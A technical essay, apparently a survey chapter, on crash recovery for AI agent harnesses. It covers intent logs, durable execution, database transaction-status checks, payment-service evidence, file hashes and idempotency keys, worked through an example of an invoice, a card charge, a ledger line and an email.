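1. Analysis. It reads forward from the last checkpoint, a note of which transactions were active and which pages had unsaved changes at an earlier moment. It finds that T1 committed and T2 did not.
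2. Redo. It reads forward again and repeats every logged change that the disk lacks, even those of unfinished transactions. Page A carries a number lower than 1, so the database inserts the invoice. Page B already carries the number 2, so the database leaves it alone.
3. Undo. It works backward through the unfinished transactions. It subtracts the 300 euros and writes record 4, a compensation log record, which describes the reversal and points to the next change of T2 to reverse, if there is one.

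Record 4 protects against a second crash during the repair. If the record reached the disk, the next restart does not subtract the 300 euros again. If it did not, the write-ahead rule kept the subtraction off the disk too, and the restart can safely make the subtraction.

### Why the same log proves less for an agent

A harness can also log an action before taking it. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta in which an agent appends each intended action to a durable log before executing it. *L3M* (2026), another agent runtime, stores the records that authorise a tool call before the call leaves the process.

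However, the database needed access to its pages to make the repair. It could read the number on page B to check whether a change had arrived, and it could write to the page to reverse that change. The harness can't read or write the payment service's storage. It could only "redo" the charge by sending it again or "undo" it by requesting a refund, and both are new requests whose outcomes are also uncertain.

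In a database, writing the log entry is the commit, so T1 committed when record 3 reached the disk. The charge, however, commits inside the payment service, and the harness records the result afterwards. *L3M* notes that the effect and the record of its result "remain two operations", and a crash can happen between them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues add that a database log describes changes in a known format, and each change has a known way to reverse it. An agent, however, may run a script that the model has just written. If the script deleted last year's exports, a log entry containing its full text would not restore them.

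If the harness always writes the intent record before sending anything, a missing record means that it sent nothing. *Agent libOS* relies on this guarantee, which still holds here.

### What each crash point leaves behind

For the charge of 1,200 euros, a crash can fall at four points relative to the log:

| When the harness crashed | Log entries for the charge | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
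| Before the intent record | None | The harness did not send the charge |
| After the intent record, before sending | Intent only | Outcome unknown |
| After the charge took effect, before recording the result | Intent only | Outcome unknown |
| After recording the result | Intent and result | The service gave that reply |

The cases in the two middle rows leave identical logs, although the customer has paid in only one of them. An intent record without a result therefore means "unknown". If a harness displays it as "failed", somebody may charge the customer again.

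The conclusion in the first row holds only if every request to the payment service passes through the intent log. An agent that can run shell commands might contact the service from a script, and the log would then show a shell command but no charge. The conclusion also assumes that the record survived the crash and that nobody has altered the log. In the last row, the recorded result proves no more than the reply itself does. A reply of "accepted" does not show that the payment settled, and even a reply of "success" does not rule out a refund the next day.

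Writing more log entries reduces the uncertainty about whether a request was sent but doesn't eliminate it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, distinguishes five intervals in which a crash can interrupt one call. The program claims the action, obtains a credential, records permission to send, contacts the service, receives the outcome and saves it. If the last entry is the permission to send, the operator cannot tell whether the program sent the request. If the last entry is the claim, the operator needs to confirm that the old process has ended before concluding that no request was sent, because a process that is still running could pick up the claim and continue.

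The operator also needs to know when the harness process ended, because the wait before checking for a charge should start then. Suppose the harness wrote the intent record at 12:00:00 and ended at 12:00:40. It could have sent the charge at any moment in between. If the service's limits call for a wait of 210 seconds after sending, the operator should read the list of charges at 12:04:10. Counting from the intent record would end the wait up to 40 seconds too early.

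Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what a log can establish without other evidence. Xu built an agent runtime with a durable ledger of actions and a test service that recognised repeated requests, then crashed the runtime after the service had made a change but before the ledger recorded its completion. When the runtime restarted and relied on the ledger alone, the outcome was ambiguous in all 100 cases. When it also checked the service, no outcomes were ambiguous. The service prevented duplicates in both settings, so an agent can avoid making a duplicate charge without being able to tell whether the original charge went through.

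The ledger was still useful. When Xu removed it along with related safeguards, successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. The trials ran on single machines against a small test database that Xu controlled, built from 24 cases, so the rates are weak evidence about real services. The 100 out of 100 result is more robust because it follows from the middle rows of the table.

An unresolved action also needs a rule for permissions and budgets. If the operator had approved one charge, restoring that approval after the crash would let the agent make a second. *KedgeFlow* counts the allowance as spent while the outcome is unknown, and *Agent libOS* does the same with single-use permissions. The drawback is that an agent whose charge was never sent may have to ask for approval again.

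### Rules for restarting a harness

Joshi turns these ideas into rules that a builder can test, presented in a catalogue of thirty "decision cards". Card S1 covers what a harness should store and how it should resume after a crash.

The harness must log a call with side effects before its tool starts, and log each result before showing it to anyone. After a crash, it closes the interrupted turn and makes sure every call has exactly one result. If the crash cut off a call, the harness adds a placeholder result with the text "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A stricter harness would instead refuse new messages until a person has resolved the unknown outcome.

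The wording of the stand-in matters because a retry would be a reasonable response to the word "failed". Balakrishnan and colleagues do something similar in a different way. When the part of their system that executes actions restarts, it adds a special entry to the log instead of rerunning the last action. This entry prompts the model to propose ways of inspecting the environment before it repeats or reverses anything. They acknowledge that a model's inspection cannot guarantee a clean recovery.

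Card S1 also covers torn lines, where a crash in the middle of a write leaves half an entry at the end of the log. If the harness then kept writing, the next entry would join the fragment and become unreadable too. Joshi's harness ends the broken line before writing the next entry and skips the broken line when reading. A harness could also cut the log back to the last complete entry. If the fragment came from a result, skipping it leaves an intent without a result, and the harness correctly treats the outcome as unknown, even if a person could make out the word "succeeded" in the fragment.

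Joshi killed the harness mid-command in three trials. After each restart, the log contained the call, and the harness told the model that the outcome was unknown. However, after a crash, a call that never started is also labelled "outcome unknown" instead of "not run", which leads to an unnecessary check. More seriously, in Joshi's list of endings, a call reported to the model as "unknown" is marked as failed on the person's screen, so an operator who relies on the screen could wrongly conclude that the call had failed.

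All of this evidence comes from one harness, a private application called Crewroom. Joshi wrote the rules, built the program and scored it, with no second assessor. The tests show that a harness can follow the rules, but they don't measure how many harnesses do.

### Handing a record over and forcing it to disk

In Joshi's harness, a record counts as "written to the log" once it has been handed to the operating system. Like the lines of the ledger file, it survives a crash of the harness but can be lost in a power cut.

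For the record to survive a power cut, the harness has to force it to disk by asking the operating system to write it out and waiting for confirmation. *Aeon* (2026), a memory system for agents, does this for each entry before updating its data in memory. It also stores a checksum, a short number computed from the entry's contents, to recognise and discard partly written entries on restart.

The difference affects the most reassuring row of the crash-point table. Suppose the harness writes the intent record at 12:00:00 without forcing it to disk, sends the charge immediately and loses power a second later. The log may contain no trace of a charge that the payment service is now processing. An operator who reads "no intent record" as "never sent" would probably send the charge again. Without forced writes, a missing record is good evidence that nothing was sent if only the program crashed,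 but poor evidence if the machine crashed. Forced writes do not help if the disk is destroyed, which is a reason to keep the log on another computer.

Safer logging takes time. Xu's full runtime, which also checked permissions and sealed its evidence against tampering, handled about a seventh as many actions per second as an unprotected one. On the slower of the two test machines, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer. These figures exclude the time an agent spends waiting for its model, because Xu replayed stored model replies. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this waiting took up most of the time in a simple programming task, even when the log was on distant servers. The added delay matters little for an agent that makes a few charges an hour.

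A log can also fail without a crash. When Xu made the runtime's evidence file unwritable at various points after the runtime had sent the request, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the runtime did not mark an action complete without stored evidence. A full disk can leave outcomes unknown in the same way.

### Checkpoints and durable execution

People can use a log to investigate a crash. Many agent builders also want the agent to resume its work afterwards, so they save checkpoints. In an agent framework, a checkpoint is a copy of the agent's state, typically the conversation so far and its position in the task. Durable execution is a more systematic version, in which a supporting system records the result of each completed step and uses these records to return a restarted program to where it was.

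The restarted program usually does not continue from the line where it stopped. Mistral AI's *Events*, a page of its workflow documentation, explains that the code runs again from the top but does not repeat completed steps. When the code reaches a completed step, the system supplies the recorded result. It continues this way until it reaches a step with no recorded result, which it executes.

Temporal is a widely used durable execution system. According to *Activity Definition*, part of its manual, a step enters the history only once it returns or produces an error, and Temporal retries a step that never reports back. A card charge interrupted by a crash could be such a step. In *Does Temporal Cluster guarantee atomicity of function execution?*, on the company's forum, a user named andrey asked what happens if a machine loses power after sending an email but before reporting it. The reply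 confirmed that another machine would run the step again, so the recipient could get the email twice.

How much runs again depends on how the developer divides the work. LangGraph is a popular framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, called nodes. LangChain's documentation page *Durable execution* states that a run resumes at the beginning of the node where it stopped. Suppose one node inserts invoice 204 and then charges the card, and the harness crashes after the charge. LangGraph would repeat both operations when it resumes. If the developer wraps each operation in a separate "task", the insert returns its saved result and only the charge runs again.

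LangGraph also lets the developer choose when to save:

- "Sync" saves each checkpoint before the next step starts.
- "Async" saves it while the next step runs, with a small risk that a crash comes first.
- "Exit" saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash in the middle loses all the progress since the run began.

An agent in "exit" mode that crashes during the email step may have no record that it already charged the card.

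Some systems let the developer decide what happens to an interrupted step. In the documentation for its durable execution toolkit, AWS calls the default "at-least-once", meaning that the step runs again after any interruption. For charging a card, it recommends "at-most-once", combined with a setting that forbids retries if there must never be a second attempt. Neither setting establishes whether the charge went through before the interruption, so the first risks a duplicate charge and the second risks never collecting the money.

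Changing when the agent saves its checkpoint doesn't help either. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of agents restored from checkpoints, considers both orders. If the agent pays before saving, a crash between the two steps can make it pay twice. If it saves the payment as done before paying, a crash between the steps can make the restored agent skip a payment that was never made.

### A saved conversation is not a saved world

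Replay works for ordinary programs because the same code, given the same recorded results, reaches the same steps in the same order. A language model may respond differently to the same conversation. In *Durable AI Loops*, an article from the durable execution company Restate, Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) therefore record the model's replies as well as the results of its tool calls, so that a restarted agent reads back its earlier decisions. Their method needs extra work to support parallel tool calls, because the order of the calls may change on replay.

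This protects only the part of the run that the system recorded. If somebody restores the agent to a point before the charge, the model generates its next actions again. *ACRFence* (2026) found in experiments that restored agents produced tool calls that differed from the originals and got past checks for duplicates. An exact-match check might stop a second charge labelled "Invoice 204" but would let through one labelled "Payment for invoice no. 204".

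A restore can include more than the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working files to the version saved at the checkpoint, without rerunning the earlier commands. In the billing example, this could remove the new line from the ledger file if the file is in the agent's workspace. The charge would remain, so the ledger would no longer match the payment service.

A long pause can cause a similar mismatch, even when the agent resumes where it stopped. LangChain gives a week as an example of how long a run may wait. Suppose the agent looks up a customer's account on Monday, finds an invoice unpaid and pauses for approval. The customer pays by bank transfer on Wednesday. When the agent resumes the following Monday, the system supplies the recorded result of the lookup, and the agent charges a customer who owes nothing. The log accurately records what the agent read on the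 first Monday, but it doesn't show that the customer has since paid.

Some saved state changes meaning without anyone editing it. *Safe to Resume?* identified 1,357 references in agents' saved state that depend on outside circumstances. For example, an instruction to send "the latest invoice" may refer to a different invoice a week later. So before a resumed agent makes a persistent change, the harness should repeat the lookups the change depends on instead of replaying their recorded results.

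## Checking the database, the remote service and the files

When the harness's log contains an intent record without a result, the operator has to check the system where the change would have been made. For the first three steps of the billing task, those systems are a PostgreSQL database, the payment company's records and the disk with the ledger file. The operator can often tell for certain from the database whether the change was made, but only if the harness saved the right identifier before it crashed.

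### When the database client dies

When the harness dies with a transaction open, PostgreSQL rolls the transaction back as it closes the connection. But according to the PostgreSQL manual, if the client disconnects during a write, the server will probably finish the statement before it detects the disconnection. If the harness sent that statement outside an explicit transaction, the server may then commit it. Suppose the harness sends one such statement to insert 50,000 invoices, then crashes at 12:00, and the statement runs until 12:03. An operator who checks at 12:01 finds no new invoices, because other sessions cannot see uncommitted rows, but all 50,000 appear at 12:03.

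PostgreSQL can check during a query whether the client is still connected, but these checks are off by default. An administrator can turn them on for servers running Linux or macOS. To detect connections lost in a network failure, they may also have to adjust the operating system's settings for checking for dead connections.

The operator should check whether the harness's old session is still open before concluding anything from a missing row. PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_activity` view lists current sessions and the statement each is running. Once the old session has ended, a missing row is good evidence that the insert did not commit, unless someone has since deleted the row or the transaction was prepared for a later commit.

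### Asking PostgreSQL for a transaction's status

The harness may also have sent the commit command and lost the connection before receiving the reply. *commitment issues*, a blog post about PostgreSQL, describes a connection that fails during the commit of an update that adds 100,000 to a balance. Reading the balance afterwards may not show whether the update was committed, because other transactions could have changed it too.

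PostgreSQL can report what happened if the harness saved the transaction's ID beforehand. For invoice 204, the sequence would be:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();  -- save this number outside the database
INSERT INTO invoices ...;
COMMIT;
```

The harness writes the number into its intent log before it sends the commit command. If the number is 48213, the operator can later open a new connection and run `SELECT pg_xact_status('48213')`. The function has four possible results:

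| Result | Meaning | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| committed | The insert took effect | Do not repeat it; check separately that the row is still there |
| aborted | The insert did not take effect and no longer can | Repeat it if the task still needs it |
| in progress | The old session is still working, or the transaction is prepared | Look for the session and for prepared transactions, then ask again |
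| NULL | The transaction is so old that PostgreSQL has discarded its status | Look for other evidence; do not treat it as aborted |

This is a report on the attempt, so "committed" remains correct even if a colleague deletes the invoice a minute later.

An ID that existed only in the harness's memory is lost in the crash. The method also needs an explicit transaction, because a standalone statement can commit before the harness receives the transaction ID. Many database tools for agents only pass on the model's statement, so to use the status function, the developer would have to make the tool open the transaction and save the ID.

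The operator should query the main server rather than a standby, a second server that keeps a copy of the data. 2ndQuadrant's *Transaction traceability in PostgreSQL 10 with txid_status(…)* explains that a program reading from a standby may have to wait until the copy catches up with a commit. Until then, the standby can give an outdated answer.

An audit may also need the commit time, for instance to establish whether a transaction committed before somebody withdrew the agent's permission at 12:05. PostgreSQL records commit times only for transactions that commit after an administrator enables this feature, and routine maintenance later removes the recorded times.

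### Marker rows

A marker row provides similar evidence in any database with transactions. The harness gives the action an identifier, such as `invoice-204-insert-1`, and saves it in the intent record. It inserts a row with that identifier into a separate table, in the same transaction as the invoice. The two inserts take effect together or not at all, so if the marker is there, the invoice insert committed. The marker also lasts until somebody deletes it, whereas PostgreSQL eventually discards a transaction's status.

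A missing marker is weaker evidence than a present one. Oracle's *Using Transaction Guard* warns that no ordinary query can determine a transaction's outcome after a lost connection, because the transaction could commit right after the query runs.

The operator can close this gap by writing to the marker table as well as reading it. This requires a uniqueness rule, which prevents the table from holding the same identifier twice. The operator tries to insert a row with the original identifier and the label "cancelled", and commits it. In PostgreSQL, the result depends on how far the original transaction had got:

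- If it has committed, the operator's insert fails as a duplicate, which proves that the invoice insert took effect.
- If it has inserted its marker but not committed, the operator's insert waits. It then fails if the original commits and succeeds if the original rolls back.
- If it has not yet inserted its marker, the operator's row gets in first. The original transaction then fails on the duplicate identifier, and the database cancels its invoice insert too.

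In each case the operator gets a final answer. Without the "cancelled" label, a later investigator might take the operator's row as proof that the agent had created the invoice.

### Oracle's Transaction Guard

Oracle's database has a built-in feature with the same effect, Transaction Guard. Each transaction has a logical transaction ID, which the database saves as part of the commit. The driver, the software that connects the program to the database, also holds the ID. After a failure, the program gets the ID from the dead session, opens a new session and passes the ID to the `GET_LTXID_OUTCOME` procedure.

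The procedure returns two yes-or-no values, one for whether the transaction committed and one for whether the whole call finished. Suppose the agent calls a stored procedure (a program inside the database) that inserts an invoice, commits and then updates the customer's balance. If the connection fails between the commit and the update, the values may be yes for the commit and no for the call. The operator then has to check the balance separately.

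If the transaction has not committed, the procedure blocks its ID so that a copy still running on the server cannot commit later. A session that then tries to commit gets the error described in Oracle's *ORA-14909*. "Not committed" is therefore final, unlike PostgreSQL's "in progress". However, the check can make an insert fail when it would otherwise have gone through a second later, so the operator should record when they made the check.

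According to Oracle, Transaction Guard is off by default and an administrator must enable it. The database then keeps each transaction's outcome for 24 hours, which the administrator can extend to up to 30 days. Transaction Guard does not cover two-phase transactions that an outside program manages. The driver holds the ID in the client's memory, so a harness has to save it somewhere that will survive a crash. One of Oracle's Java drivers can notify a program each time the ID changes, so the program can save the new one.

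### Transactions left in doubt

Two-phase commit is a method for changing two databases together, which a task may need to do if, for instance, one holds invoices and the other holds customers' balances. A coordinating program first has each database prepare its transaction, which means saving it so that it can almost certainly be committed later. Once every database has prepared, the coordinator has them all commit. If the coordinator crashes between the two phases, it leaves transactions in doubt, neither committed nor rolled back.

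A prepared transaction does not roll back when its client dies. According to Crunchy Data's copy of the PostgreSQL manual page *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, the transaction no longer belongs to the session that created it, and its full state is on disk. It can therefore survive a crash of the harness or the database server. PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* notes that a transaction should normally stay prepared only very briefly, but that outside problems can prolong this.

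For a transaction in this state, `pg_xact_status` returns "in progress", however long ago the harness stopped. The operator can find the transaction in the `pg_prepared_xacts` view, which lists each prepared transaction's ID and the name the coordinator gave it. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the name can be up to 200 bytes long, enough to hold the identifier from the harness's intent record.

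The user who ran the transaction, or an administrator with full rights, can commit it from any session, according to PostgreSQL's *COMMIT PREPARED*. They first need to know what the coordinator decided. If the balances database has already committed, rolling back the invoice would leave a changed balance without an invoice. If the coordinator's log contains no decision and neither database has committed, the operator can roll back both after making sure the coordinator will not restart and try to commit them.

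Crunchy Data warns that a transaction left in the prepared state for a long time interferes with the database's ability to reclaim storage. The transaction also keeps its locks, so other programs may have to wait for the rows it changed.

### Schema changes that commit early

Some databases can commit a transaction without a commit command. MySQL, for example, automatically commits the open transaction before it runs most statements that alter the schema, which is the structure of the tables. A log that shows an open transaction and no commit command is therefore not enough for an operator to conclude that nothing changed.

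Suppose the agent opens a transaction, inserts invoice 204, adds a column for payment dates and then crashes. MySQL commits the invoice just before it starts adding the column, so a rollback would not remove the invoice, even though the log contains no commit command. Some less obvious statements also commit the open transaction, including granting a user permissions, locking tables and starting a new transaction. MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes similar behaviour in MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL.

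In PostgreSQL, the same crash would undo both the invoice and the new column. Bytebase's *postgres vs mysql ddl transaction* lists only a few operations that can't be rolled back this way, such as creating a database.

According to MySQL's *Atomic Data Definition Statement Support*, a change to a table in InnoDB, MySQL's main storage engine, either completes or rolls back, even if the server halts partway. The operator therefore does not need to look for a half-added column, but does need to check the column and the invoice separately. Deleting a whole database is not fully protected. The server removes the database's folder last, outside the protected operation, so a crash at that moment can leave the folder on the disk after the database is gone.

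### Evidence from the payment service

The operator usually cannot look inside the payment company's database and has to use the records that the company makes available. Besides the difference between querying an attempt and querying the current state, Zhu and colleagues list other properties that affect what a query can prove. Its answer may or may not be authoritative, a change may take time to appear, and the query may not be able to single out the operation in question. The usual sources of evidence for the charge of 1,200 euros compare as follows:

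| Source | Attempt or current state? | How stale it may be | Why "not found" may not be final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation-status address | Attempt | Usually little | The request may still be in transit, or the status record may have expired |
| Lookup by the caller's reference | Usually current state | Seconds or minutes, if it uses a search index | The charge may be late or not yet indexed |
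| List of charges | Current state | From none to several minutes | The charge may be late, or a filter may hide it |
| Webhook | A past event | Seconds to days | Delivery may have failed |
| Provider's request log | Attempt | Often minutes | The request or its log entry may still be on the way |

An operation-status address, such as the status monitor that can accompany an HTTP 202 reply, gives the most direct evidence of an operation's state. But the client often learns this address from the service's first reply, so if the connection dropped before that reply arrived, the operator doesn't know where to look. Some services avoid this by letting the client choose the operation's identifier in advance.

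Many payment services also let the caller attach a reference to a charge. The harness can save the reference in its intent record before sending the request, so the operator still has it after the crash. The reference should identify both the invoice and the attempt, for example `invoice-204-charge-1`. If two attempts carry only the invoice number, the operator can find both charges but can't tell which attempt caused which charge. Unlike an idempotency key, an ordinary reference doesn't prevent a second charge.

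Without a reference, the operator has to search the list of charges by customer, amount and time. The search can produce a false match if the customer pays 1,200 euros for something else on the same day. It can also miss the charge if the operator reads only the first page of a long list, or if the list leaves out pending payments.

One query to a service may return older data than another. In the simulated ticket service that Li built for testing agents, the list of recent tickets is always up to date, while the search function lags by two minutes. The search functions in these tests also return a record only if it contains every word of the query. An agent that searches for "invoice 204 hosting" would miss a record labelled "Invoice 204" even after the lag has passed.

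The operator can test a query by running it for a charge that they know went through recently, such as one from two minutes ago. If that charge doesn't appear, the absence of the agent's charge is little evidence that it didn't go through. The test also reveals simpler mistakes, such as searching the company's test account instead of its live one.

A webhook can supply evidence that the operator didn't know to ask for. The payment service sends it to an address that the company registered earlier, usually on a different server from the harness, so it can arrive even after the harness has crashed. A charge that commits at 12:30 might produce a webhook at 12:31, after checks of the list have stopped. Services may send the same webhook more than once, so the operator should count distinct charge numbers instead of messages. They should also check the webhook's signature, because anyone who knows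 the address could send a false one. A missing webhook doesn't prove that no charge was made, because the receiving server may have been down.

The provider's request log can contain the reply that the harness never received, such as a final refusal. Some providers let customers view these logs, and others release them only through support staff, which may take hours. The operator should give the support staff the reference, the time range and the amount, since the provider may have handled thousands of requests in the same minute.

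Even if the charge is missing from all of these sources, the original request may still be in transit. In Li's tests, when a write had committed and only its confirmation was lost, the most capable models duplicated it in just 0.5 per cent of runs if told to act exactly once. They avoided duplicates by checking before retrying. When the request was still in transit, the same models found nothing, retried and created a duplicate in 56 per cent of runs.

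Sources may also contradict each other. A webhook might report a successful charge that the list doesn't show, perhaps because the list hasn't updated yet or because the webhook concerns another account. The planner that Zhu and colleagues built produces an explicit error when an observation fits none of the possible states, instead of continuing with the most convenient one. An operator should likewise leave the charge unresolved until they can explain the conflict.

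### The ledger file

For the third step, the operator can open the ledger and check whether it contains one complete line for invoice 204. This is enough for a single line in a short file, but if an agent has edited dozens of files, the harness can make the check easier by recording hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the hash.

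Before editing a file, the harness computes one hash of its current contents and another of the contents it intends to write. It saves both in the intent record. After an interruption, the operator computes the file's hash again:

- If it matches the first, the file has its old contents.
- If it matches the second, the file has the intended contents.
- If it matches neither, the edit may have stopped partway, or another program may have changed the file.

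In the last case, the operator has to compare the text itself. A colleague might have added a line for invoice 205 after the agent finished, which would change the hash without damaging the agent's line. A hash describes only the file's current state, so even if it matches the old contents, the agent may have made the edit and somebody may then have reversed it. A match is also weak evidence while a command the agent started is still running, because that command could still change the file.

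Writing a new copy of a file and renaming it over the old one avoids half-finished edits, but for this to survive a power cut as well, the harness needs four steps:

1. Write the complete new ledger to a temporary file in the same folder.
2. Force the temporary file to disk.
3. Rename it to the ledger's name, which replaces the old version.
4. Force the folder to disk, because the folder's own data records which file has which name.

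If a crash before the third step leaves a temporary file behind, the operator should not finish the job by renaming it. The file may be incomplete, and renaming it would erase any lines added to the ledger since the crash.

Harnesses often leave out the second step because everything appears to work without it. The operating system may then save the rename before it saves the contents. If the power fails in between, the ledger can be empty or cut short after the restart, with the old version gone. When a program writes directly into an existing file, a power cut can leave a mix of new and old data, or a file of the new length with meaningless data at the end.

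These results depend on the file system, the part of the operating system that organises files on the disk. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, tested six Linux file systems and found that they differ widely in which changes survive a crash and in what order they reach the disk. They also examined how eleven widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and Git, save their data, and found 60 weaknesses that a crash could expose. A harness that recovered correctly on a developer's laptop might therefore damage its files on a server with a different file system.

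If the harness crashed but the machine kept running, some of what the operator reads in the ledger may exist only in memory, and a power cut could erase it after the operator has signed off on the step. The operator can prevent this by forcing all pending writes to disk before reading the ledger.

### What version control shows and misses

Programmers usually keep their files in a version-control system such as Git, which stores successive versions of a project. After an interruption, `git status` lists the files that differ from the last saved version, and `git diff` shows the changed lines. These commands are often the quickest way to see what a coding agent did.

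Both commands miss some changes. `git diff` does not show the contents of untracked files, which are files not yet added to Git. `git status` lists them, but by default it leaves out files that Git is set to ignore, such as logs, local settings and password files. Git also has no record of changes outside the project's folder, so the project can look untouched even if an agent has edited a settings file in the user's home folder.

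An agent can also commit its own changes in Git. `git status` may then show no changes, because the files match the latest commit. The operator should compare the project with the commit that was current when the run began, which the harness must have recorded. If the agent could push commits to a shared server, the operator should check there too.

Git does not show which program made an uncommitted edit. If a developer had uncommitted work in the folder before the run, Git shows it together with the agent's edits. Saving a separate copy of that work before the agent starts makes it possible to tell the two sets of edits apart.

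A Git lock file found after an interruption, often `index.lock`, shows that an operation began, but not how far it got. The process that created it may still be running, so the operator should check before deleting the file.

### The order of an investigation

The order of the checks matters, because a process that is still running can make an earlier finding wrong. For the billing task, the operator can work through six steps:

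1. **Stop new work.** Turn off automatic restarts and retries as well as the agent itself, because a durable execution system might otherwise send the charge again during the investigation. Copy the log and any temporary files before restarting anything.
2. **Find processes still running.** Look for shell commands on the harness's machine, old sessions in the database and queued jobs at the payment service. Note when the harness process ended, because the wait in step 5 starts then.
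3. **Collect identifiers.** From the intent records, take the transaction ID, the marker, the charge's reference, any idempotency key and the file hashes. Check whether the log has gaps or a broken last line.
4. **Query the authoritative store.** Use the main database server, the payment service's own records and the actual file. The agent's closing message and a copy of the database are useful only as leads.
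5. **Allow for delay.** If something is missing, wait until the limits on transit time and visibility have passed, then look again. Write down the time of each query, because "no charge at 12:01" and "no charge at 12:05" can support different conclusions.
6. **Classify each action.** Record it as committed, not committed, pending, partial or unknown, together with the evidence. "Not committed" should mean that the action can no longer take effect. If it still could, it is pending or unknown.

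After these checks, the findings might be:

| Step | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Insert invoice 204 | PostgreSQL returns "committed", and the row is there | Committed |
| Charge the card | An intent record, but no charge in an up-to-date list | Unknown |
| Add the ledger line | The hash matches the old contents, and no process is still running | Not committed |
| Email the customer | No intent record in a log that the harness forced to disk | Not committed |

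The charge is unknown here because the payment service has published no limit on how late a request can take effect.

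## Repeating an action without doing it twice

If the harness had sent the missing charge with an idempotency key that the payment service honours, the operator could still resolve it by sending the same request again with the same key. The service would either make the charge or return the result of the one it had already made, so the operator wouldn't first need to find out what happened to the original request.

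### Operations that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times leaves the same state as performing it once. If *f* is the change that the operation makes to a state *x*, then

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Setting the status of invoice 204 to "sent" is idempotent because repeating it has no further effect, whereas adding 300 euros to a balance is not. Repeating an idempotent request can still return a different reply. In the simulated billing service that Li built, a second request to refund the same charge returns an error, but the customer receives exactly one refund.

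Repeating an idempotent operation can still do damage if something else has changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent sets an invoice's status to "sent" at 12:00 and receives no reply. At 12:10 the customer complains, and a colleague sets the status to "disputed". If the agent repeats its request at 12:15, it overwrites the colleague's change.

A conditional write avoids this, because the service applies it only if the current state matches what the caller expects. An agent using Li's ticket service can make its request to resolve a ticket conditional on the ticket still being "open". If the first attempt succeeded, the repeat gets a conflict error and changes nothing. The error does not show who resolved the ticket. Also, if somebody reopens the ticket, a delayed copy of the first request will resolve it again. A condition on a version number that rises with every change is safer, because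 version numbers are never reused.

Each successful charge request creates a new charge, so the service has no earlier state to compare. An idempotency key lets the service check whether it has already received the request.

### A charge repeated under one key

The payment company Stripe documents its keys in detail. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the client generates the key, and the service saves the status code and body of its reply to the first request that carries it. Later requests with the same key get the saved reply. Suppose the harness chose a key for the 1,200-euro charge and wrote it into the intent record before sending anything. What a second request does then depends on the state of the first and on whether the harness sends the same key and parameters:

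| First request | Second request | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Went through, reply lost | Same key: the service returns the saved reply | 1 |
| Still running | Same key: the service returns a conflict error, and the harness waits before trying again | 1 |
| Delayed, arrives after the second | Same key: the second request makes the charge, and the service answers the late original with the saved reply | 1 |
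| Went through, but the service has since removed the key | Same key: the service treats it as new | 2 |
| Went through for 1,200 euros | Same key, different parameters: the service returns an error | 1 |
| Went through, or will | New key: the service treats it as new | 2 |

An agent that only checks the list of charges before retrying will fail in the third row's case. If both requests use the same key, it doesn't matter which arrives first.

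Idempotency keys expire after a period that varies by service. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives a minimum of 24 hours for the first version of its API and a 30-day window for the second. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing service Chargebee, gives 30 minutes. A harness that resumes after a week's pause and resends an interrupted charge under its old key could charge the customer again. Stripe advises clients using the first version to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to check the charge itself, the request log and any webhooks to find out what happened.

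The check on parameters prevents a client from accidentally reusing one payment's key for another. It can also cause an agent's retry to fail, because a language model asked to repeat a call may reword the description of the charge. If the model responds to the error by generating a new key, it starts a second charge. The harness can avoid this by resending the stored request instead of having the model write it again.

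Some harnesses compute the key from the request. Sah and colleagues derive it from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, so a restarted program can recompute the key without having saved it. But a reworded argument produces a different key, and if a task calls for two identical payments, both get the same key and the service makes only one. A random key saved in the intent record avoids both problems if the record survives the crash.

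An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate without revealing the outcome of the original request. Once the first version of Stripe's API has begun executing a request, it saves the result, even if that is a server error, and returns it to every repeat. A repeated error therefore doesn't show whether the customer paid. The second version tries to finish failed or partly failed work and returns an updated reply. In both versions, if an error occurs before execution, such as a rejection for sending requests too fast, the harness can fix the cause and try again.

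### The proof that keys suffice

Li proves that keys solve the problem that checking alone cannot. The proof assumes that the service executes a request with a given key at most once and returns the original outcome to repeats. It also assumes that repeating the request with the same key resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement.

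1. Every copy of the request carries the same key. This includes the original, any copy that the network delivers twice and every retry.
2. The service executes a key at most once, so the copies together produce at most one effect.
3. The agent continues until an acknowledgement arrives, so the request takes effect at least once.
4. The action therefore takes effect exactly once.

The argument covers all five hidden outcomes. A retry performs the action if the original request was absent, and only fetches the result if the original committed. If the original is late, either it or a retry performs the action, and the other does nothing. A partial batch continues from the first missing row, and a request that the network delivered twice runs once. The agent follows the same rule in each case, so it does not need to know which outcome occurred.

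The service has to record the key and the charge together, since a crash between the two could leave a charge with no record of its key. It must also handle two copies of the request that arrive at the same moment, and keep the key until the last copy has arrived. Real services may not meet all of these requirements.

The third step needs an acknowledgement that the action took place. If the service keeps returning a saved server error, or the agent gives up during a long outage, the agent never gets one, and the only remaining guarantee is that the action won't happen twice. The proof also doesn't show that the charge was still wanted, since the customer may have paid in another way.

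### What tool annotations declare

Before repeating a call, a harness needs to know whether the tool can tolerate it. Model Context Protocol lets a server attach annotations to each tool for this purpose. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no annotations:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may be destructive instead of only adding something.
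- `idempotentHint`: a client can safely call it again with the same arguments.
- `openWorldHint`: it deals with outside entities.

If a server declares nothing about a tool, the client should assume by default that the tool makes changes, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. According to the post, many servers omit the annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

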